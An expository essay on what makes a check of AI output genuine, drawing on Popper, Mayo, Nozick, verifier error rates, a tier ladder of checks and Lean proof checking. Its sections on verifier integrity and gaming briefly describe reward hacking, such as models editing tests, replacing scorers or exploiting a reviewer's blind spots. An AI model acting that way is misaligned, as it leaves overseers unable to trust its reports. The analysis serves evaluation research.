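# When External Checks Constrain What an AI Model Outputs

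## What it means for a check to constrain an output

Verifying an AI output means putting it through a checking procedure before relying on it. The procedure may be a set of software tests, a proof checker (a program that confirms every step of a formal proof), a second AI model, a review of the cited sources, a laboratory experiment or a human reader. Some procedures would stop most wrong answers, while others let wrong answers through about as often as right ones, yet people tend to call an output "verified" after it passes any of them. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed several criteria for distinguishing the two kinds of procedure.

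A mathematical result from July 2026 shows the difference on a single answer. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, whose formulas use only sums and products of variables and numbers. It held that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample on 20 July and credited Claude Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, with work leading to it.

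The answer consists of three formulas that map a point (x, y, z) to another point. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives them along with three different starting points that all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The shortest formula, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, gives the last coordinate. At the starting point (1, −3/2, 13/2), it equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as required. If the model had written 3x instead of 2x, the result would be 1, the three points would map to three different places, and anyone checking the arithmetic by hand would notice.

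A program that checks only whether each formula is a polynomial with its brackets closed would accept the same formulas, but it would also accept the version with 3x. The answer passes both this check and the arithmetic one, but only the arithmetic gives any reason to trust the coefficient of x.

### Why fluent text is no evidence of truth

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given some text. It adds a token, then repeats the computation on the longer text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to continue text from a corpus that often holds trillions of words. In posttraining, developers train it further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it answers questions instead of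 continuing them.

Neither stage guarantees truth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model pretrained only on true statements would still produce false ones, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They argue that posttraining does not reliably fix this because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

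Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, hold that language models form no beliefs or models of the world, and that users come to accept plausibility in place of verification. Pretraining rewards next-token prediction, but Millière and Buckner think it is a fallacy to infer that prediction is all a model can do. The Jacobian counterexample fits their view better. Whichever view is right, fluency does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The three wrong birthdays came out in the requested format, as smoothly as the right one would have.

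### The vocabulary and the counterfactual test

A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, whether software, a model, an instrument or a person runs it. It can accept a wrong output, which is a false pass, or reject a right one, which is a false alarm. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) sets separate limits on these errors, which it calls false accepts and false rejects. Separate limits matter because a check that rarely makes one error may often make the other. Soon after the Jacobian counterexample was found, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery, and Claude replied that no counterexample existed. Anyone who had used that reply as a check would have raised a false alarm and rejected a correct result.

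The specification of a check is the condition it tests, which may differ from the claim the user cares about. Substituting three points into the map tests whether they land together, but not whether the determinant is constant. Without a constant determinant, the map would not be a counterexample, since many ordinary polynomial maps send several points to one place. Ramos and colleagues therefore checked the map in Isabelle, a proof checker, and their proof also covers the entries of the determinant. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish an author's claim from the artefact that is run (a formal theorem, a script, a simulation) and from the resulting verdict. A verdict can be correct about the artefact without supporting or refuting the claim.

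A check constrains an output if it would probably have stopped or changed a wrong one. Philosophers of science call the probability that a test would expose a false claim the test's severity. The fact that an output passed does not show whether the check would have caught a mistake. It helps to consider a particular mistake, because the same check may be excellent at detecting one error and unable to detect another, as the substitution is unable to detect a faulty determinant.

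*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) quantifies how much a check constrains an output, using the example of an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that a model claims is free of clashes. If the organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a clash fails with a probability of at least one divided by the number of requirements. With 20 requirements and a single clash, that is 5%. This probability is low, but it is known and holds whatever the model writes in its own defence. Asking the model to explain how it avoided clashes gives no such known probability. The paper allows clarifying questions to guide later checks but does not count the answers as evidence.

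A procedure that rejected everything would do very well on the counterfactual question but be useless, so false alarms need to be counted separately. There is a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. Each check added to the schedule review makes it more likely that someone will notice a clash, but also that a tired organiser will misread a correct entry.

### Filtering, revising and rewarding

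What it means for a check to stop or change an output depends on where in the process the check occurs. Most people picture a filter that checks each finished answer and blocks the ones that fail. In a common variant, the model produces several answers and the check chooses among them.

A check can also send an answer back for revision, in which case the error must be both caught and fixed. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) gives separate probabilities to flagging a false claim and to removing or repairing it once flagged. If critics flag 80% of false claims and half of the flags lead to a repair, 60% of the false claims survive. Revision can also change the claim itself. Eigner and colleagues describe AI systems that keep rewriting a formal translation of a proof until the proof checker accepts it, and the accepted version may prove a different theorem from the one the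 author stated.

Developers also use checks to reward a model during training. The model produces answers, the check scores them, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring kinds of answers more frequent. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this check, the verifier, as a separate component that supplies the reward. The verifier can be simple. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests supplied with the problem, and a short factual answer counts as correct if a small second model, shown the reference answer, replies "yes".

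*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the same scoring method to pick the best of several finished attempts and to reward models in training. When the method picks an attempt, it has checked the answer the user receives. Rewards in training shape the model's habits months before it produces that answer, and false passes shape those habits as well as true ones. "Trained with verified rewards" is therefore some evidence about how often a model is right, but any particular answer may not have been checked at all.

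### How much a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the two error rates into a level of confidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass ÷ share of wrong answers that pass)

Suppose a model answers 70% of some kind of question correctly. Before any check, the odds that an answer is right are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. If a check passes 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, passing it multiplies those odds by 95/90, or about 1.06. The odds rise to 2.46, a confidence of about 71%. If the check instead passes 95% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones, passing it multiplies the original odds by 19. They rise to about 44, a confidence of about 98%.

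| Of 1,000 answers, 700 right and 300 wrong | Check that passes 90% of wrong answers | Check that passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong answers passed | 270 | 15 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 71% | 98% |
| Right answers among those rejected | 35 of 65 | 35 of 320 |

The first row is identical for both checks, so someone who tested them only on correct answers could not tell them apart, and might even prefer the weak one because it rejects less. The weak check looks worse in the last row, since more than half of the answers it rejects are correct.

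Confidence in an answer that passes also depends on how often answers are right before the check. On harder questions, where only 20% are right, a pass from the strong check raises confidence to about 83%, so roughly one passed answer in six is still wrong.

Real checks fall between these two and beyond them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, reports that one LLM judge (a language model used to assess another's output) had a false-pass rate of 33.6% and a false-alarm rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. If confidence in an answer starts at 70%, a pass from that judge raises it to about 85%. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions, rejected 39.2% of right answers but passed only 2.0% of wrong ones, so a pass raises confidence from 70% to nearly 99%. The comparison probably overstates AceMath's advantage, because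 the wrong answers it was tested on were artificially corrupted, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder to spot. Still, it shows that the false-pass rate is the first one to ask about when deciding how far to trust an answer that has passed.

The other extreme is a check that passes almost everything. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations, and had AI reviewers judge suspected errors in the notes. Strict review confirmed between 2.8% and 30.8% of the suspected errors, depending on the kind of error, while a lenient reviewer confirmed between 63.0% and 94.3%. Because the lenient reviewer confirms most suspected errors, its confirmation adds little information.

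### Why a weak check can look rigorous

The effort put into a check does not enter this calculation. Making a check more detailed, expensive or technical, or repeating it many times, does not make a pass stronger evidence of a correct answer if the check still accepts wrong answers as often as before.

Detail is probably the easiest thing to mistake for rigour. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates AI answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. When answers came with an explanation arguing for them, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 75%. The study's accuracy figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from about 53% to about 58%. Palod and colleagues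 conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, which is a little strong. Each group had only 25 people, so the five-point rise could easily be chance, and the explanations did help people recognise right answers. But the results give no sign that these explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers. People accepted the fewest wrong answers, about 47%, when the explanation argued both for and against the answer.

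*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) adjusts the cost of a piece of evidence by dividing it by how decisive the evidence is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking a major proof may take experts months and then settle the matter. A noisy empirical study may take just as long and settle very little, so its effective cost is far higher.

Technical checks have the same weakness. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, has a second model attack each proposed result, but warns that failing to break a claim does not certify it. The guide also acknowledges that each of its simulations used a single random seed, the number that fixes a computer's "random" draws, so a claim could have held up with that seed and failed with another.

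Repetition is the harder case, because it sometimes works. The conference organiser who draws a fresh requirement each time lowers the chance of missing a clash from 95% after one draw to about 60% after ten. Running the same test on the same answer ten times catches no more errors than running it once. A panel of similar critics falls between these two cases, and *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* shows that adding critics cannot remove errors that all of them overlook. Weak checks add confidence slowly even when their errors are entirely unrelated. Ten of the 90% kind would together raise confidence from 70% to 80% if an answer passed them all, far less than one strong check would.

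*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, follows the spread of auditing through British public life and explains why people keep paying for checks that catch so little. Auditors need something to measure, so where an organisation's aims are vague, the audit ends up supplying them. *In checking, we trust*, a 1997 review of the book in Times Higher Education, quotes Power's verdict that how well an organisation works is "not so much verified as constructed" by the auditing. In British universities, his example, editing books and organising conferences lost their official value once assessors measured research output, and academics had reason to write more and teach less.

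Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, asks why such auditing keeps growing when so many of the people audited complain about it. One reason is that an audit provides legitimacy by signaling transparency and control, whether or not it finds anything. The other is that staff who produce audit records year after year come to treat them as the facts of performance, and arrange their work so that it can be audited.

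Power was writing about organisations, but the pattern fits an AI product with a "verified" label fairly well. The review log and green ticks reassure a client equally whether or not the review could have caught an error. False alarms bring complaints within the hour, but a false pass looks like a right answer until somebody relies on it, so the log gives no one a reason to fix the check. Power does not think auditing is inherently hollow, and argues that records can help an organisation see and act on a value it would otherwise neglect. For an AI check, the records that could do this are those showing which outputs it rejected and which wrong ones it let through.

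## Criteria for telling a real check from an apparent one

Someone has to decide what counts as a check working before a log of rejected outputs can show whether it did. The oldest criteria come from philosophers of science, who tried to distinguish observations that support a theory from those that merely fit it.

### Risky predictions and severe tests

Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture on how he came to his philosophy of science, recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

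Popper objected to Adler's psychological theory because no behavior could count against it. Under the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water may feel inferior and need to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who dies trying to save a child may feel inferior and need to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Inferiority feelings would have explained anything else the two men did, so neither case supports the theory. An LLM judge that can find some merit in any essay has much the same problem, because its praise doesn't support the claim that an essay is good.

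Einstein's theory of gravity implied that stars seen close to the sun would appear slightly displaced, which astronomers could observe only during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed the stars in 1919 and found the displacement. If there had been no displacement, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. He adds in a footnote that older physics could account for about half of the displacement, if gravity pulls on light as it does on a thrown ball. Detecting the displacement was therefore a much weaker test of Einstein's theory than measuring its size.

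Popper never worked out how to tell how severe a test is, in the view of the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, also denies that a sincere attempt to find flaws is enough. An honest critic may be using a method that cannot find them. Her own definition has two parts. Data support a claim only if

1. the data agree with the claim, and
2. the claim would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false.

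Adler's cases agreed with his theory, but they would have agreed with it just as well if it were false.

*Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) treats severity as a function of the test, the result and the claim. The claim is easy to forget. Suppose a model writes a program that passes 20 tests on random inputs. A program that fails on 10% of inputs would pass all 20 with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the claim "this program fails on fewer than 10% of inputs" has a severity of about 88%. But a program that fails on 1% of inputs would pass the same 20 tests about 82% of the time, so the claim "this program fails on fewer than 1% of inputs" has a severity of only about 18%. The program would have to pass about 300 tests to raise the severity of the second claim to 95%.

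Mayo and Spanos insist that severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. If a model is seldom right, many of its answers that pass even a severe check can be wrong. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know both how severe the check was and how likely the answer is to be true.

Popper and Mayo also disagree about whether passing a test justifies relying on what passed. For Popper, surviving severe tests shows only how a theory has performed so far, and gives no warrant for relying on it. Mayo and Spanos think a test is good only if someone can show that it seldom errs, and that passing such a test does justify reliance. Anyone who checks an AI output in order to use it is already assuming, like Mayo and Spanos, that passing a test can justify reliance.

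Mayo warns in particular against the shortcut of comparing a claim with a single weak rival. She criticises the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. For example, seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the Bayes factor favouring "90% of swans are white" over it is infinite. But that one swan hardly rules out that 30% or 60% of swans are white. A check that picks the better of two AI answers has the same weakness, since the chosen answer may only be less wrong than the other.

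Many Bayesian statisticians reply that once the data are in, only the data's probability under the hypotheses matters, not how the test might have turned out. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about checks on AI outputs, because both calculations use the share of wrong answers that pass. But Mayo's point about rival hypotheses still applies, so that share has to cover all the kinds of wrong answer the model gives, not just one that is easy to spot.

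### Sensitivity, safety and the morning paper

Robert Nozick asked a closely related question about knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not have believed it if it were false (a condition philosophers call sensitivity) and would have believed it if it were true. For someone who believes whatever passes a check, these conditions roughly mean that the check rarely passes false claims and rarely rejects true ones.

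Nozick saw that the method of forming the belief matters. A grandmother sees her grandson visiting and can tell he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine to spare her worry, so she would have believed it anyway. Nozick still says she knows he is well, because she could have told by looking at him if he were ill. Similarly, a manager who would have published a model's figures regardless can learn from a recalculation that they are right, as long as the recalculation would have revealed a wrong figure.

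Ernest Sosa thought sensitivity was too demanding. In "How to Defeat Opposition to Moore" (1999), he describes dropping a bag of rubbish down the chute of his apartment building and says he knows it will soon be in the basement. His belief is not sensitive, because he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down. Sosa proposed a condition called safety instead, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. His belief about the bag meets this condition because bags almost never snag.

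Safety is a sensible standard for deciding whether to rely on an output, but a poor one for judging a check. Suppose a model converts currencies correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, and a clerk stamps every conversion "checked" without reading it. The stamped conversions are about as safe to rely on as the belief about the bag in Sosa's example, but the stamp doesn't make them any safer. If an update made the model worse, the clerk would go on stamping. The stamp fails the standards of sensitivity and severity because the clerk would also stamp a wrong conversion.

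Section 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a well-known example of a merely apparent check. A man is unsure whether he remembers a train's departure time correctly, so he pictures the timetable page. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page can confirm the time only if there is some way to test whether the man remembers the page correctly. Otherwise he is like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to confirm a report, when a false report would appear in every copy.

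A second copy of the newspaper would reveal a smudged digit in the man's own copy, so it is a fair test of whether he has read what the editors printed. Asking a language model the same question again is a little better than buying another paper, because the model's answers vary. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which showed that it was guessing. If it had picked up a single wrong date in training, it would probably have repeated that date all three times. The second newspaper lacks independence, which is the degree to which a check's errors are unrelated to the errors of whatever it checks.

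### Whether anyone must understand the model

None of these criteria cover how a model produces an output. Some philosophers consider this a serious gap because a trained neural network is opaque. Anyone with access can read its billions of numbers, but nobody can explain intelligibly how they produce a given answer.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) describes the view that justification has to come from inside the algorithm. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and the person has reason to think the account is accurate. His example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The system could display a graph linking the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells, and defenders of transparency would point to that graph as the reason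 for believing the output.

One way around opacity is to use the model only for ideas. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, takes up this argument from the philosopher Eamon Duede, who distinguishes discovering a claim from justifying it. For example, in research published in 2021, mathematicians trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic quantity, from measurements of the knot's geometry. Its accuracy of about 78% suggested that the signature and the geometry were connected, and further analysis identified the three measurements that mattered most. The mathematicians guessed a relationship, found counterexamples, refined the guess and proved the result. The proof justifies the theorem, so nobody needs to know how the network made its predictions.

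This works only where some other justification is available, and a patient with an AI diagnosis and no further test doesn't have one.

Durán proposes computational reliabilism for such cases. It holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated it, and that a system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Durán groups it into the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes by which a research community comes to regard a method as reliable.

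Durán says that accuracy alone does not make a model reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network to label faces "criminal" or "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no criminal convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. Durán still counts the classifier as unreliable. He notes that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the planets' positions well while misdescribing how they move.

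Severity explains what went wrong more precisely than reliability does. Shuffling the labels severely tested the claim that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, since it would have exposed a network that merely memorised labels. It hardly tested the claim that faces reveal criminality, because any other difference between the two sets would have produced the same high score and the same collapse once the labels were shuffled. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out effects of lighting, angle and clothing, but they could rule out only the differences they thought of.

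A critic can look for this kind of fault without inspecting the model's internals. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test based on Popper's and Mayo's ideas. The evaluator names something the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race in university admissions, and one or more outcomes it may predict, such as later grades. The evaluator then calibrates the predictions to each outcome and measures their average error against each. The algorithm passes only if its error is larger for the forbidden quantity than for every permitted outcome, by more than chance would explain. In Coston's admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. A pass is evidence against that one fault, but a failure to pass is inconclusive because the test may miss a real difference.

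Reliabilism has another limitation, which matters more to someone judging a single answer. Knowing that a process is right most of the time doesn't help them identify the exceptions. Mayo and Spanos imagine a student who scores very high on a hard exam. They think the fact that this student could hardly have done so well without mastering the material is a better reason to trust the score than the fact that inferences from such scores are rarely wrong in the long run. Mayo therefore treats good average performance as necessary for severity but not sufficient. A benchmark score measures a model's average performance, but a user usually wants to know whether one particular answer is right.

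Peters was replying to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who raised a different objection to opaque models in 2023. Scientists cannot check everything themselves, so they depend on colleagues who can take responsibility for their work and their instruments. Koskinen argues that because nobody fully understands how an opaque network reaches its outputs, nobody can take full responsibility for it, which leaves scientists with no one to trust. Peters thinks this asks too much, since parents are responsible for what a three-year-old does without understanding the child's brain, and researchers have limited insight into their own reasoning. On his account, taking responsibility for a system requires being able to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. He concedes that outside controls on AI may not yet match those on scientists.

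*Of opaque oracles*, a paper in the journal Synthese, responds to Koskinen using the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2 without anyone understanding everything it learned in training. They need convincing empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context where they use it, and trustworthy researchers must have carried out the evaluation properly. This seems right, but it leaves much of Koskinen's worry in place, because scientists must now trust whoever tested the network instead of someone who understands it. A user who cannot find out who tested it, or which proteins they tested it on, is not much better off.

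Reliability looks least satisfying as a criterion in mathematics, where a proof is supposed to settle the matter. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. The computer spent over a month on 1,834 cases, far too many for anyone to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental, because the result now depended on computer programs being reliable.

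Tyler Burge disagreed, arguing that Appel and Haken's program extended their reasoning in the same way that memory does when a mathematician uses a lemma she remembers proving, without first testing her memory. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept this and ask whether it extends to neural networks. They imagine a network that classifies graphs by whether they can be coloured with four colours, and has never been wrong. If it classifies all 1,834 cases as colourable, that is strong evidence for the four colour theorem, but it does not provide a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge that rests on reasoning alone, because nobody can say what reasoning the network carried out. But they argue that a priori knowledge is possible if an opaque model writes a proof and the proof is accepted by a checker that works through it as a human would, even when it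 is too long for anyone to read.

Duede and Davey's comparison is useful to someone choosing a check because it shows how a track record differs from a proof checker. A model with a perfect record could still make its first mistake on case 1,835, whereas a proof checker tests the argument in question, regardless of the model's past successes. Whether the resulting knowledge counts as a priori makes little difference to the choice.

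### The verification ladder

Machine-learning researchers have mostly wanted a practical way to sort the many kinds of check in use. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks them in eight tiers by soundness and resistance to gaming. Soundness is whether a pass entails that the claim is true. Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for an AI system to pass the check without establishing the claim.

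| Tier | Kind of check | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests, scores for individual steps | Programming |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Substitute measures and learned scores | Automated research loops |
| VI | Human expert judgement | Human–AI collaboration |
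| VII | Agreement among AI agents, activity logs | Multi-agent systems |
| VIII | A model's own judgement | LLM judges |

In their survey, Ding and colleagues rank human experts surprisingly low, below both executable tests and learned scores, because a persuasive output can mislead an expert but cannot make a proof checker accept a bad proof. This justifies putting experts below executable tests, but it is harder to see why they belong below learned scores, which come from another model. Ding and colleagues warn that models can game such scores, and they cite work in which agreement with the truth drops sharply as soon as a reward stops being mechanically checkable.

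Ding and colleagues found that most AI research systems rely on Tiers V to VIII of the ladder. Nine of the systems they examined could propose, test and revise ideas in a closed loop. In seven of these, the test was a mechanical re-run, and in another, only the developers vouched for it. Physical experiments had validated the loop in only one, CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents.

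Their definition of soundness needs some care, because a check is usually called sound if it never accepts an output that fails the condition it tests. A proof checker can therefore be sound even when the formal statement differs from the user's claim. Ding and colleagues know this, and say that the ladder classifies checks, not systems. When an AI system translates a conjecture into formal language and proves it, the proof gets Tier I, but the translation gets only Tier V or VIII. Similarly, an AI system that runs a telescope can get Tier III for deciding where to point it and Tier VI or lower for interpreting the observations. They describe a recurring failure in which the unchecked parts of a result gain credibility from the best-checked part.

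Splitting an output into separate claims helps, but a check's tier still does not settle how severely it tests any one of them, because tiers rank kinds of check and severity depends on the particular test and claim. Suppose a model writes a program to calculate delivery charges, and the program gets every parcel over 30 kg wrong. Forty automated tests that all use lighter parcels are a Tier II check, and they cannot catch the error. An accountant's review of ten random orders is a Tier VI check. If a fifth of all orders are over 30 kg and she recognises any wrong charge she sees, she has about an 89% chance of catching the error.

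Such calculations tend to leave out the possibility that a model has learned to game the check. The 89% figure assumes that the program's errors are unrelated to which orders the accountant reads. If a model has learned that she never looks at overseas orders, or that a confident note in the margin satisfies her, the figure no longer holds. Mayo's definition covers this in principle, because severity depends on the whole procedure, including how the output was selected. In practice nobody can calculate severity without knowing that history, so the ladder is still useful as a rough ranking of which checks are hard to game.

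### Three conditions for an automatic check

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers the day-to-day running of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses checks as rewards. It gives three conditions that an automatic check, such as a test, a rule-based check or formal verification, has to meet.

A real check has to run reliably. A test may fail because a server ran out of memory, and such a failure is not evidence that the answer is wrong. The survey describes a training system, AgentCPM-Explore, that discards attempts whose outcome it cannot fairly attribute to the model.

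A real check needs an adequate specification, meaning that the condition it tests represents the task. Helff and colleagues, cited in the survey, gave models puzzles that called for a general rule. A check that looked only at the given examples also rewarded models that merely listed those examples. They exposed this by rewriting the puzzles in a logically equivalent form, in which a general rule still works but a list does not.

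Finally, the verifier has to stay intact. A model that can edit files may be able to edit the tests, replace the program that scores it, or find answers left on the machine. Doing any of these is a form of reward hacking, in which a model passes a check or earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task.

These conditions are easier to use than a definition of severity, because an engineer can investigate each separately and knows what to repair when one fails. But they don't replace that definition. The 20 random tests of a program could run perfectly, test exactly the right thing and stay out of the model's reach, and still miss a 1% failure rate about four times out of five.

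The conditions also suit software better than they suit judges that are themselves learned models. For these judges, Zhang and colleagues list different problems: systematic bias in scores, uncertainty in individual judgements, and weakness against unfamiliar or adversarial outputs. Neither list includes independence from the model under review, although bias comes close. A second copy of a model may run without errors, answer exactly the question the user cares about and be safe from tampering. But if it learned the same falsehood in training, it will still approve the first copy's mistake.

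### Who checks the checker

All of these criteria require some knowledge of how the check behaves, which has to come from another check. The sociologist Harry Collins made this problem famous in *Changing Order* (1985), using the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors were good. A good detector gives the right result, but physicists disagreed about what the right result was, because they didn't know whether there were waves to detect.

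Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, and that physicists ended the dispute partly by social means, such as deciding whose competence to trust. A similar problem arises when an LLM judge and a human reviewer disagree about a new piece of research. Nobody yet knows the right answer, so it can't be used to determine which is the better judge.

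Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, replied in "How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress" (1994) that scientists can usually escape the regress through calibration, which means testing the instrument on a case where they already know the answer. For example, a new spectrometer should reproduce the known lines of hydrogen before anyone trusts its reading of an unknown substance. Weber's critics did something like this when they fed pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their method of analysis detected the pulses better than Weber's did.

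Weber answered that real gravitational waves might not resemble the pulses. As Collins points out, calibration assumes that the known case is enough like the unknown one. The same doubt applies to planted errors, which are mistakes someone deliberately adds to the material to see whether a check catches them. A model's natural mistakes may look quite different from planted ones.

Franklin accepted that calibration did not settle the Weber case by itself, but the critics had other evidence. Some had applied Weber's own method of analysis to their data and found nothing. They had also found an error in one of his computer programs, and he had reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings turned out to be more than four hours apart. None of this evidence depended on knowing beforehand whether gravitational waves were reaching the bars. Franklin's reply is more convincing for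 most practical purposes, although it works case by case and offers no guarantee.

Someone faced with a "verified" AI output can proceed in the same way, by gathering evidence about the check that does not depend on already knowing whether the output is right. Five questions direct the search:

1. Does the check test the claim that the user cares about?
2. Does the check share the model's mistakes?
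3. Did anyone select the output, or train the model, to pass this check?
4. How often does the check pass wrong outputs?
5. Did someone actually run the check, and did a failure change the output?

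## Compare the claim with what the check tests

You can find out whether a check tests the claim that matters by writing down the claim and what a pass establishes, then listing what the claim requires that a pass doesn't establish.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an AI model. Many came with code for Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, and anyone who notices the accompanying Lean code might assume that Lean has checked the proof. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, contains enough information to test that assumption:

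- Claim: Lech's conjecture is true, with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic (technical features of the objects it concerns).
- What a pass establishes: Corollary 5.4 of the paper is true.
- What lies between: everything in the conjecture that goes beyond Corollary 5.4.

Corollary 5.4 is an impressive result, but it isn't the conjecture. Buzzard counts about 38 papers like this among the 290 results that came with Lean code. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it covered every main theorem, but readers who saw the word "Lean" could easily assume that it did.

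Even so, a proof checker leaves a smaller gap between the claim and what the check tests than other checks do. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why. The claim that a program is safe covers every possible input, so no finite number of passed tests can establish it, and the gap always includes the inputs that nobody tried. A theorem is provable if just one proof exists, so a checker can settle the claim by examining that proof. A failed search for a proof is much less informative. Kang and Kim show that any model with a limited number of attempts will miss infinitely many provable statements, however good its guesses are.

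### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. The statement is code that specifies what to prove, such as that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. A person or an AI model then writes the proof, usually as a series of short commands such as "use induction on a". Lean expands these commands into a proof term, a complete record of the argument in which every step applies a basic rule of logic.

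A small program called the kernel then checks the proof term against the statement. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. Programmers use type checking to stop a program from adding a number to a name, and the kernel uses the same kind of check to confirm that a proposed proof of a + b = b + a is valid. Lean's creator, de Moura, describes the software that builds proof terms as untrusted by design in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). If that software, or the AI model using it, produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it.

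The rules of Lean's kernel come from type theory, whereas most mathematicians learn set theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites work from 1997 showing that results in one can be translated into the other, given some extra assumptions about very large sets. Under those assumptions, a theorem in Lean is also a theorem of ordinary mathematics.

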